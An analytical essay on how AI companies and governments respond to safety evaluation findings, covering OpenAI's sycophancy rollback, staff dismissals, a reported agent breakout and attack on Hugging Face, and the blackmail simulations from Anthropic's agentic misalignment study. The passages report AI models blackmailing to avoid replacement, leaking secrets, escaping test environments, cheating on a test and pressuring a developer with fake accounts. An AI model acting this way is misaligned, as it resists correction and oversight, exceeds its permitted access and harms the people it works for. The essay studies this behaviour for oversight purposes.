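Before OpenAI released an update to its model, the standard tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results and began to withdraw it three days later. It later said that launching had been the wrong call.

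This case looks more like an honest mistake than the others here. The testers' complaints were mostly about tone and style, and nobody seems to have invented an explanation or moved a threshold to get the update out. Setting aside the testers' unease as a matter of taste could still be interpretive denial, and the company had no test for sycophancy before launch, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

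OpenAI misread the user trial. A model that flatters people is likely to get good ratings from them, so the trial could not have revealed the problem and may even have favored flattery. A good result in such a trial therefore does not address a tester's suspicion that the model flatters users.

OpenAI later promised to let concerns of this kind block a launch even when the metrics look good, which was acknowledgement, at least in principle. The emails about monitoring came after this promise, but it covered the behaviour of models about to launch, not the supervision of tests.

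### Setting the date before the test

OpenAI squeezed safety testing of the original GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, into a single week, according to a Washington Post report relayed by The Decoder. Three people told the Post that the safety team felt pressed to hurry a new procedure for testing catastrophic risks because leaders had already chosen a launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. A spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

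Companies routinely plan launches before they finish testing, and a launch party is easy to cancel. A week might also be long enough for testing if most of the tests are automatic. But if the launch date is so firm that no result could change it, the company has committed itself to implicatory denial before anyone sees a score.

Outsiders could judge how firm launch dates are by counting the launches that a worrying result has delayed or stopped. OpenAI has now stopped at least one. 凤凰网 reports that in late September 2026 the company announced it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns. By then OpenAI was under intense scrutiny over the Hugging Face attack, so the decision shows that the company can stop a launch, but not that it would have done so in 2024.

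Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thought a company post on its approach to safety put the burden of proof in the wrong place. According to Fortune (2025), he objected that the post treated concerns as alarmist and seemed to require "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acted. Thiokol's engineers faced much the same demand the night before the Challenger launch. Brundage had already left OpenAI and was criticising a piece of writing, so his remarks are stronger evidence of the attitude the company expressed than of how it made any particular decision.

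### What reached the board

Former OpenAI director Helen Toner was one of the board members who removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, days before he returned. In May 2024, she said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors had no real way of knowing how well those processes worked. She also said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

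OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and found that concerns about product safety or security did not cause it. This contradicts Toner less directly than it seems to. Directors can dismiss a chief executive because they no longer trust what he tells them, and safety may be only one of the subjects they distrust him on.

Toner and Altman were already on bad terms. Fortune (2024) reports that Altman had rebuked her for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. That gives her a reason to be harsh about him, but it also suggests how he responded to criticism from a director. If her account is accurate, giving the board wrong information was literal denial in the broad sense used here, though she was describing procedures, not a particular test result that someone had hidden.

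Five people told Reuters that OpenAI employees had complained to the company's top leaders and directors about weak protection of its secrets, in some cases before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). Staff argued that foreign governments could get hold of sensitive technology fairly easily. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

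OpenAI replied that it is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in security. According to one of the sources, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026, almost four years after the earliest complaints. The complaints were about theft, not dangerous models, but they are still relevant because if the directors had heard them, a lack of information cannot explain the delay. Toner's account implies that better reporting to the board would fix the problem, but the security complaints suggest that it would not be enough.

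### The three dismissals

By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager who had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as Forlini reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

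A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source of a leak about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. They wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", and that they had followed the norms in place at the time. They also urged OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors.

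Each of them reports a different reason for being dismissed. The last column of the table suggests what an independent reviewer could examine.

| Employee | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer | Records that could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | His messages to METR, and the rules in force when he sent them |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed | The material he sent, and his managers' replies |
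| Wang | Access to an executive's email | She had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported opening a message by accident | Her requests to the IT department, and a log of the messages she opened |

OpenAI said in a public statement that it had fired the three employees "after a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and strongly agreed with the employees' recommendations.

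Nobody disputes that Korbak and Balesni dealt closely with outsiders or that Wang still had access to the inbox. People disagree about whether any of this broke a rule, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed them if they had not worked on safety. The company has not said publicly what information they allegedly mishandled or who received it. It may have good legal reasons for keeping personnel matters private, but Korbak says it gave him nothing in writing either. METR declined to comment.

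OpenAI had reason to worry about its secrets. On 13 October the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. After years of complaints that too many employees could see too much, the company might well have begun to enforce its rules more strictly. That would explain sudden dismissals for conduct that had seemed normal a month earlier, but not why the company dismissed three safety employees in particular.

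A reviewer could adapt the second sign of denial, treating welcome and unwelcome results differently, to this case by looking for employees outside the safety teams who shared similar material with a business partner or kept access to an inbox they no longer needed. The charge of retaliation would be much stronger if OpenAI only warned those people, but would look weak if it dismissed them too. Outsiders cannot request these records, but the committees that received the letter could.

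Dismissing an employee, whatever the motive, does not deny a finding, but it can affect whether the next one gets reported. In the earlier example of a warning that passes through four people, if fear lowered each person's chance of passing it on from 80% to 70%, the warning's chance of reaching the top would fall from 41% to 24%. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They are not neutral witnesses, and a confidential survey of remaining staff would be better evidence.

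### The preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team was responsible for assessing whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and for designing ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report for The Next Web. The next day, The Next Web added OpenAI's denial and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing.

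A company spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company says it has research leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, who all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times had also reported that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for separate subjects, and it has not withdrawn its report. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The company and the newspaper agree on much of the arrangement but disagree about whether people organised this way are still a team.

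Whether anyone studies all the results together matters more than the name. Constantin argues that no single team now has the whole picture. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates why that could be dangerous, because it involved hacking skill, long periods of independent work and a disregard for limits. A specialist in only one of these might have found nothing remarkable. Jain could combine the findings, but she would then depend on summaries from each group, as the shuttle programme's senior reviewers did.

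A central team might not do better. General Motors' mixed committee of engineers still missed the link between the ignition switch and the airbags. Reorganising a team is not denial, since it does not reject any finding. OpenAI could test the new arrangement by giving staff the separate May and June alerts, with identifying details removed, and seeing whether anyone connects them.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

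In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It called for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signatories from OpenAI and credit Wang with coining the term "pacing".

The 394 signatures show that the worry extended beyond a few departing employees, but not what most employees thought. They would represent about 8% of the staff at a company of 5,000 people and about 5% at a company of 8,000. Some who did not sign will have disagreed, while others may have been afraid, too busy or unconvinced that letters help. The signatories may also have agreed on little, since one could fear losing control of AI and another could simply want more time to run tests.

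A signature also isn't evidence that managers ignored anything. An employee can believe that the whole industry is moving too fast while thinking that their own company handles its test results well. The petition may be more useful for its effect on the people who signed. An OpenAI employee who knows that hundreds of colleagues have signed can no longer take their silence in meetings as a sign that they aren't worried, as the students in the smoke-filled room did with each other.

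OpenAI's leaders did not reject the idea. In August they used the word "pacing" in the title of their announcement about Astra's hacking ability, and the company later slowed some of its work. They may have been responding to the petition, the attack itself or outside pressure, and the timing fits all three.

### Testimony from other companies

Most of the public testimony about specific warnings has come from OpenAI's employees. At Anthropic, the best-known critic is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He believes both companies care more about beating each other than about safety, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. The speaker of New York City Council asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October,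 according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

Coxon's complaint was about priorities rather than any particular test result that Anthropic had dismissed, so it offers little evidence about literal or interpretive denial. It is relevant to implicatory denial because he said that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Bénabou's basic model cannot explain such people. They might say that they can do more good inside a company than outside it, or that a rival would carry on without them. These reasons could be sincere, but they also help justify keeping a well-paid job.

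Google DeepMind employees have said less in public. The NZ Herald reported that one current and one former employee signed a 2024 open letter asking for better whistleblower protection. Andrew Strait, who once worked on ethics and policy at DeepMind, told reporters that year that outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies follow their internal policies, according to the Sun Journal. He worked for a research institute by then, so he was also speaking as an outsider.

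Filings in a lawsuit against Meta by New Mexico's attorney general, made public in January 2026, allege that safety staff objected to AI companions capable of sexual conversations with minors, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, resisted tighter limits. Meta replied that the state had picked out documents to give a false picture. Former xAI employees told The Verge in February 2026 that little remained of the company's safety work. The charge is serious but unspecific, and calling it denial would require an example of a finding and the company's response to it.

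OpenAI has had more public quarrels than other AI companies, and journalists have spent years cultivating sources there, so its prominence in this evidence does not prove that its managers listen less than others do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and one of its sharpest critics, called its safety measures very poor in September 2026 but added that the other companies were not much better.

### What leaks and resignations can establish

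A leaked email can prove that someone gave a warning, but it is weak evidence that the company was careless. Suppose that 1,000 employees work on a company's models, and that each has a one in 200 chance of emailing an executive in any six months to complain about the company's testing. The chance of at least two such emails in that time is about 96%, so reporters looking into an incident will nearly always find some, even at careful companies. The executives' reply is better evidence, because a careful company would have investigated the complaint or explained why it was wrong. This is why the damaging part of the report about OpenAI is the answer that the two employees received.

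People who resign are not a representative sample of a company's staff. Satisfied employees tend to stay, and they are seldom free to defend confidential work by describing it. But some who leave know a great deal. David Robinson, who resigned in the autumn of 2026, says he helped draft OpenAI's risk framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model releases. Few people were better placed to see how the company turned test results into published conclusions.

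In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing a model and then fixing the problems that appear. This "guarantees periodic failures", he wrote, and the failures grow as the models become more capable. He argued that mistakes are now too serious for this approach, and that the company should plan like the aviation or nuclear industry. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay, along with OpenAI's reply that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson knew OpenAI's method well, but his criticism of it does not amount to an accusation that a result was concealed in any of the 12 reports.

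Critics may also say less than they know. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the 2024 open letter came with few specific allegations, and suggested that agreements the employees had signed might have kept them from saying more. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that some staff believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this but later acknowledged that Bing had run a small trial with an early version of the model before the safety board Microsoft shared with OpenAI had reviewed it.

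## How policymakers have responded to evaluation findings

A government can still act on a warning that a company's managers set aside. Officials explain their decisions in speeches, letters and veto messages, so outsiders can examine their reasoning. But an official who does little about an alarming result may reject the finding as false, doubt that it reveals much about real use, or accept it and judge that regulation would do more harm than good.

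Rejecting a sound finding is literal denial. Doubting its relevance is interpretive denial only if the evidence supports the more worrying reading. Opposing regulation is ordinary policy disagreement, but it becomes implicatory denial when officials use their objections to avoid steps to which those objections do not apply. For example, a minister may oppose licensing for fear that it would drive AI companies abroad, but that fear does not justify letting them keep accidents secret. Governments rarely announce in advance which findings would make them act, so critics can seldom accuse them of breaking a promise, as they can with some companies.

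### Blackmail in an invented company

In 2025 Anthropic ran simulations in which AI models worked for invented companies. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports that the models had harmless business goals and could send emails and read sensitive information. They then faced either replacement or a change in the company's direction that conflicted with their goals. Models from every developer tested resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets in at least some cases. Fortune (2025) reports that, when given the opportunity, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose an engineer's affair 96% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

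David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, called the AI blackmail study irresponsible in Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*. He said the researchers had to revise their prompt more than 200 times to produce blackmail, and that the model was following a form of instruction. He added that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild".

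Sacks had a fair point about the prompt. The experiment shows that models can resort to blackmail, but it doesn't measure how often they would. Researchers who rewrite a scenario until a model misbehaves, then report the rate for the final version, are stopping at the first bad result, much as the Deepwater Horizon crew stopped at the first good reading. If only one of 200 versions produced any blackmail, a rate of 96% in that version would average out to about 0.5% across all 200, and the rate in everyday work might be far lower still.

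His claim about instructions is much weaker, because Anthropic found that models often disobeyed direct commands not to behave this way. Describing that as following instructions is interpretive denial. His remark about real use was reasonable when he made it, before the Hugging Face attack. Two incidents since then began in hacking tests and did not involve blackmail, but they had real victims. OpenAI's agents broke into a company to cheat on a test, and Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a developer.

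Officials who doubt the study could ask for better measurements. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes measuring how strongly a prompt pushes a model towards drastic action, so that researchers could compare contrived prompts with those businesses use.

Representative Neal Dunn was more worried than Sacks. At a congressional hearing in June 2025, he stressed that the blackmail had happened in an experiment, then asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whether he should be concerned. "You shouldn't be worried," Clark replied. He said AI companies do this research and publish it, increasingly in partnership with government bodies such as CAISI, the American centre for testing AI (U.S. Congress, 2025). Clark also suggested studying Chinese models for the same behaviour. Dunn asked whether Chinese systems could hide their intentions, said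 he was not sure he felt a lot better, and moved on to another witness.

Clark had explained why the public would hear about bad behaviour, not why it is harmless. His answer also depended on continued publication. In a letter a year later, Senator Budd's office (2026) raised reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. There may be a good reason for such an order, since details of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. But a complete ban would also cover findings that are safe to publish, and withholding those would be literal denial in the sense used here.

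In January 2026, Lord Goldsmith told Britain's House of Lords that the blackmail experiment offered a glimpse of losing control. Lord Leong, the minister who replied, did not mention the experiment (Hansard, 2026). He cited the AI Security Institute's tests of more than 30 models and funding of up to £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable. He warned against both underreacting to threats and "overcorrecting against innovation", and said the government preferred to regulate most AI at the point of use.

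Leong had to answer twelve speakers in a few minutes, so his silence about the experiment is poor evidence of denial. The funding also shows that the government took the general risk seriously. But regulation at the point of use does not suit this finding, because a hospital or bank can do little about a tendency that comes from a model's training. When Lord Clement-Jones asked whether the approach gave developers a free pass, Leong said the government was still working out at which level to regulate. Lord Colgrain complained that the government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and then stalled. That delay is better evidence of implicatory denial than Leong's silence.

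### Governor Newsom's veto

California's SB 1047 shows how an official can reject a remedy without denying the problem. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Supporters relied mostly on forecasts and expert warnings because no single alarming test result had prompted the bill.

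Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. In his veto message he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size, which could give the public a false sense of security because a small specialised model might be just as dangerous.

This objection is reasonable, but it supports a broader bill at least as well as a veto. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also applies only to models above a certain size, so the weight of the earlier bill's duties, which leading AI companies had opposed, probably mattered more to him than how it selected models. Even so, this was a policy disagreement, and his later actions are better evidence of that than the veto message. He asked a group of experts for advice and then signed a milder law, which critics have since used to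 challenge OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The White House after the Hugging Face attack

Two days after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). On 29 July a reporter asked Trump about new controls. He replied, "We're looking at controls," but he did not want to restrict American companies and come second to China (Mitchell, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*, 2026).

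Trump did not dispute the finding, and he had given the same reason before. AP's *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* reports that he had earlier called off a signing ceremony because he feared the order would get in the way of America's lead. His consistency makes the argument less likely to be an excuse, but it may also mean that the incident did not influence his judgement. He could have answered that doubt by naming an event that would change his mind.

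The attack provided some evidence that controls can backfire. According to Platformer, the administration had made AI companies limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. When Hugging Face's engineers tried to analyse the attack with American models, the safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked them. The engineers used a Chinese model instead, according to informationmatters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #7*. But Trump was wrong to say that China has "virtually no controls". Clement-Jones had told the Lords that Britain lagged behind even China in regulating generative AI offered to the public.

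In early August the White House showed companies the final version of its voluntary testing framework. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) says it contained no process for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, even though such an incident had just occurred. Competition with China does not explain this omission, because reporting an incident would hardly slow a company down. The framework may have been nearly finished before that attack, and an official said the White House was still working with industry on how to carry it out. If the final arrangements still lack such a process, implicatory denial will describe the omission better.

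### Bills and letters from Congress

Members of Congress proposed new powers within days. Senator Mark Warner had suggested government testing before the disclosure. Reuters describes three proposals, which would have applied to the July attack in different ways.

| Proposal | What it would do | Would it have helped in July? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a model takes risky action its developer did not intend | Probably not, because nobody at OpenAI noticed the intrusion while it was happening |
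| Independent security audits | Make developers submit their most powerful models to accredited auditors | Perhaps, if the auditors also examined the test environment |
| Testing by the National Security Agency | Require a government test before public release | Only if the agency could also watch the company's own tests, where the agents escaped |

Members also wrote to OpenAI. Casar (2026), a Democratic representative, complained that the company had answered his questions mainly by referring him to reports it had published or helped with. He still wanted to know how often its models had reached the internet without permission, what level they were assigned under its Preparedness Framework, and whether it had told any government agency about the attack.

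In a letter, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". If that is accurate, some staff were less surprised by the attack than outsiders were. Blumenthal asked for a list of all such incidents and the date the board's safety committee learned of the breaches. A week later OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour, but it had promised disclosure rules before he wrote, so we cannot conclude that the letter prompted them.

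In September Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to Axios' *Scoop: OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). This was acknowledgement in Cohen's sense, though it required little of policymakers. Congress had not yet passed a law on how companies should report incidents, but seven weeks is a short time to pass one.

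Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Their committee chairs will then be able to issue subpoenas, whereas members like Casar could only send letters. Hawley will lose his chair, but several of the proposals have bipartisan support. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Trump could still veto it. If he does, his reasons will deserve the same examination as Newsom's, including whether he then supports a milder law.

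### Officials who overstate a finding

An official may also do the reverse of interpretive denial and place a finding in a more worrying category than the evidence supports. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, asking it to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers (Iowa Attorney General's office, 2026). They also told it to stop this type of hacking test until it could show that it had the tests under control.

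Much of the policymakers' letter has held up. They wrote that multiple red flags had preceded the attack, and OpenAI's technical report later confirmed the warnings. They were also right to ask for a conditional halt, because a permanent one would have been a form of chosen ignorance, leaving the company unable to learn what its models could do. But they wrote that OpenAI had "unleashed" a model, which suggests a deliberate release, when the agents had broken out of a test.

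Alabama went further three weeks later and issued a subpoena. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General's office called the attack a "massive" data breach and accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight". The office did not identify any Alabamian whose data the agents had taken, although most people would take a massive data breach to mean stolen customer records. OpenAI also had some oversight, since its staff investigated alerts in June and July, though they handled them badly. A subpoena is a good way to check such claims, but the office announced its conclusion while it was still asking for the evidence, in the same document.

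Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless". This criticism is easier to defend for the decision to resume testing on 7 July than for the weeks before, when different staff had each seen part of the problem. He also cited three Anthropic researchers who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Their forecast may be a reason to regulate AI, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI's staff mishandled an alert. Exaggeration also helps a company avoid the subject, because the company can rebut the exaggerated part and ignore the rest.

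Goldsmith was more careful. He said the blackmail had happened in an experiment, but he did not mention that the engineer was fictional or that the researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options.

### Britain, the European Union and what officials heard in private

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the Hugging Face attack carried "material national security risks", according to informationmatters. It also reported that neither the National Cyber Security Centre nor the AI Security Institute had yet published anything about the attack. Narayan treated the attack as serious, but it is unclear whether the government did anything in response.

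The European Union's AI Act was already law and might apply. As Axios notes, it requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. These reports need not be public, so outsiders cannot tell from official statements whether OpenAI filed one or how EU officials responded.

The American evidence has the same problem. A briefing for Kratsios could have summarized OpenAI's public announcement or described in detail how the agents escaped. Sam Altman met several senators on 29 July and said they had discussed the hack "a little bit" (Sen, 2026, *Trump Considers AI Controls After OpenAI Breach*). A senator who heard only a reassuring version that day and then did nothing would have been poorly informed rather than in denial.

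Officials may also know more than they can say. In a letter released by Senator Warner's office (2026), senators complained that the administration had placed export controls on AI models and then fully lifted them on 30 June without making its standards clear. They accepted that the administration "may have been responding to real security concerns". If so, the government acted firmly on a finding that the public never saw, and anyone judging it only by its speeches would have wrongly concluded that it had done nothing.

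Dated records of what officials in Washington and London learned about the Hugging Face attack would help show whether those who did little had known enough to do more. The Australian parliament obtained such records about the Medicare breach.

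## Field evidence on designs that counteract denial

Dated records can show afterwards who ignored a warning. Some institutions have also tried to make warnings harder to ignore, and researchers have measured the results in pollution control, corporate fraud and medicine. The strongest evidence comes from western India, where pollution auditors reported far fewer false readings once the factories they inspected no longer chose or paid them.

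### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to send the state regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but taking the emissions readings properly cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors had probably never taken them.

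*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a test of a different arrangement, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the regulator. The test covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. A randomly chosen half followed new rules for two years.

| New rule | Problem under the old rules |
|---|---|
| The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random | A plant could hire a lenient auditor and drop a strict one |
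| A central fund paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees | A plant could make payment depend on the result, and the usual fee did not cover the work |
| Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced | An auditor could keep the fee and invent the numbers |
| In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees according to accuracy | An auditor gained nothing by taking more care |

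Each rule would have been weak alone. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have won auditors business, even with some repeat readings. Without repeat readings, auditors could have taken the higher fee without reporting more accurately.

The colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with about a fifth of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant was within the limit. This was literal denial, and the auditors apparently invented many of the false readings.

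Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% reduction. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the highest 1% of readings nearly halves it. The reduction was clearest for water pollution, and air pollution did not change significantly.

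Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four rules. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but something else may have changed at the start of that year. Roughly 30% of plants submitted no audit, whichever rules they were under. The trial lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors had it run longer.

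Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors and fixed fees to the whole state in 2015. But according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), nobody was yet repeating readings on site four years later. Officials checked the audit reports by reading them, which would not reveal a plausible invented number. We therefore cannot infer from the trial's results how well the state's version works.

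India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules in August 2025 that also require random assignment of auditors but leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest that payment can create. The rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment.

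### Confidential reports and rewards for whistleblowers

Employees often learn of a problem before auditors do, but they may fear punishment for reporting it. Since 1976, American aviation has tried to reduce that fear by having NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collect reports of errors and close calls. NASA removes names before it shares the reports, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

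The scheme is a sensible remedy for literal denial, but its effect is hard to measure. It covers the whole country, so there is no comparison group. The number of reports is also a poor measure of success, because it rises both when flying becomes more dangerous and when people become more willing to report.

The evidence on paying whistleblowers is better. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied how 216 corporate frauds came to light. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than any other group, and the Securities and Exchange Commission exposed 6.6%, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010). Employees played a larger part in health care, where the False Claims Act often lets people who report fraud against the government keep a share of the money it recovers.

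The comparison with health care suggests that rewards work, but health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards, including in how much of its income comes from the government. The sample contains only frauds that somebody exposed, so it cannot show how many employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offered whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in financial enforcement actions above $1 million. Chicago Booth's *Do whistleblowing laws work* reports that Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated this provision made corporate financial fraud 12% to 22% less likely. Nobody can count undetected frauds, so any such estimate must rely partly on indirect signs. Other financial reforms in the same law may also have had an effect.

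A reward does not remove the personal hardship of reporting. *Whistle-blowers' experiences in fraud litigation against pharmaceutical companies* notes that whistleblower cases under the False Claims Act recovered more than $9 billion between 1996 and 2005. According to Bankhead (2010), many of the whistleblowers in that study felt their payment did not match their sacrifices.

Rewards of this kind also need money to share. An employee who reports an ignored safety test may be warning of harm that has not happened, in which case there is no money to recover. A fine for ignoring the test could provide the money, but only if the law already makes ignoring it an offence.

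### Naming the main outcome before a trial

Interpretive denial is easier when researchers can decide which results matter after seeing them. A public registry makes this harder by recording a trial's primary outcome in advance. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements against cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). If nothing had changed, a drop this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

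Registration may not have been the only cause of the drop. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, so a new drug had less benefit to add, and scientists may already have found the treatments with large effects. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether industry sponsorship or the use of a placebo explained the drop, and found that neither did.

Larger trials could also produce more disappointing results. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 very large trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome, and that the very large trials tended to have less favourable results than the smaller trials before them. Trial size explains less of Kaplan and Irvin's result, because they included only large trials.

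Null results have also become more common in a period when registration was already routine. In *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology*, the share of fertility trials without a significant result rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025, while the share with at least 700 participants rose from 20% to 83%. The earliest group had only five trials, so the increase in null results could easily be chance, but the change in trial size illustrates how much else can change while researchers study one reform.

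Registration probably explains some of the drop in the heart trials, though the before-and-after comparison cannot show how much. A more direct test would compare the outcome researchers registered with the one they emphasised in print. Even perfect registration protects only the outcomes researchers name. It would not have settled the dispute over Vioxx and heart attacks, because VIGOR's main outcome was stomach problems.

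### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

Many organisations try to prevent one-sided interpretation by asking someone to play devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments they believed came from other people. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the amount should be low, and a third either agreed too or argued for a high amount.

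Some participants believed this third person sincerely disagreed, while others knew the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) explains that the researchers had written the arguments in advance and used the same ones for both kinds of dissent. Any difference in the participants' thinking therefore came from whether they thought the dissenter was sincere.

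The devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view, whereas sincere dissent led them to consider other possibilities. In a related experiment, sincere dissent produced better solutions than a devil's advocate, even when participants knew that the advocate privately held the view being defended. In *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth said that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

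The pattern seen in students also appeared in an experiment with 201 employees and managers. Groups whose members really disagreed were better at avoiding a one-sided search for information than groups with an assigned critic.

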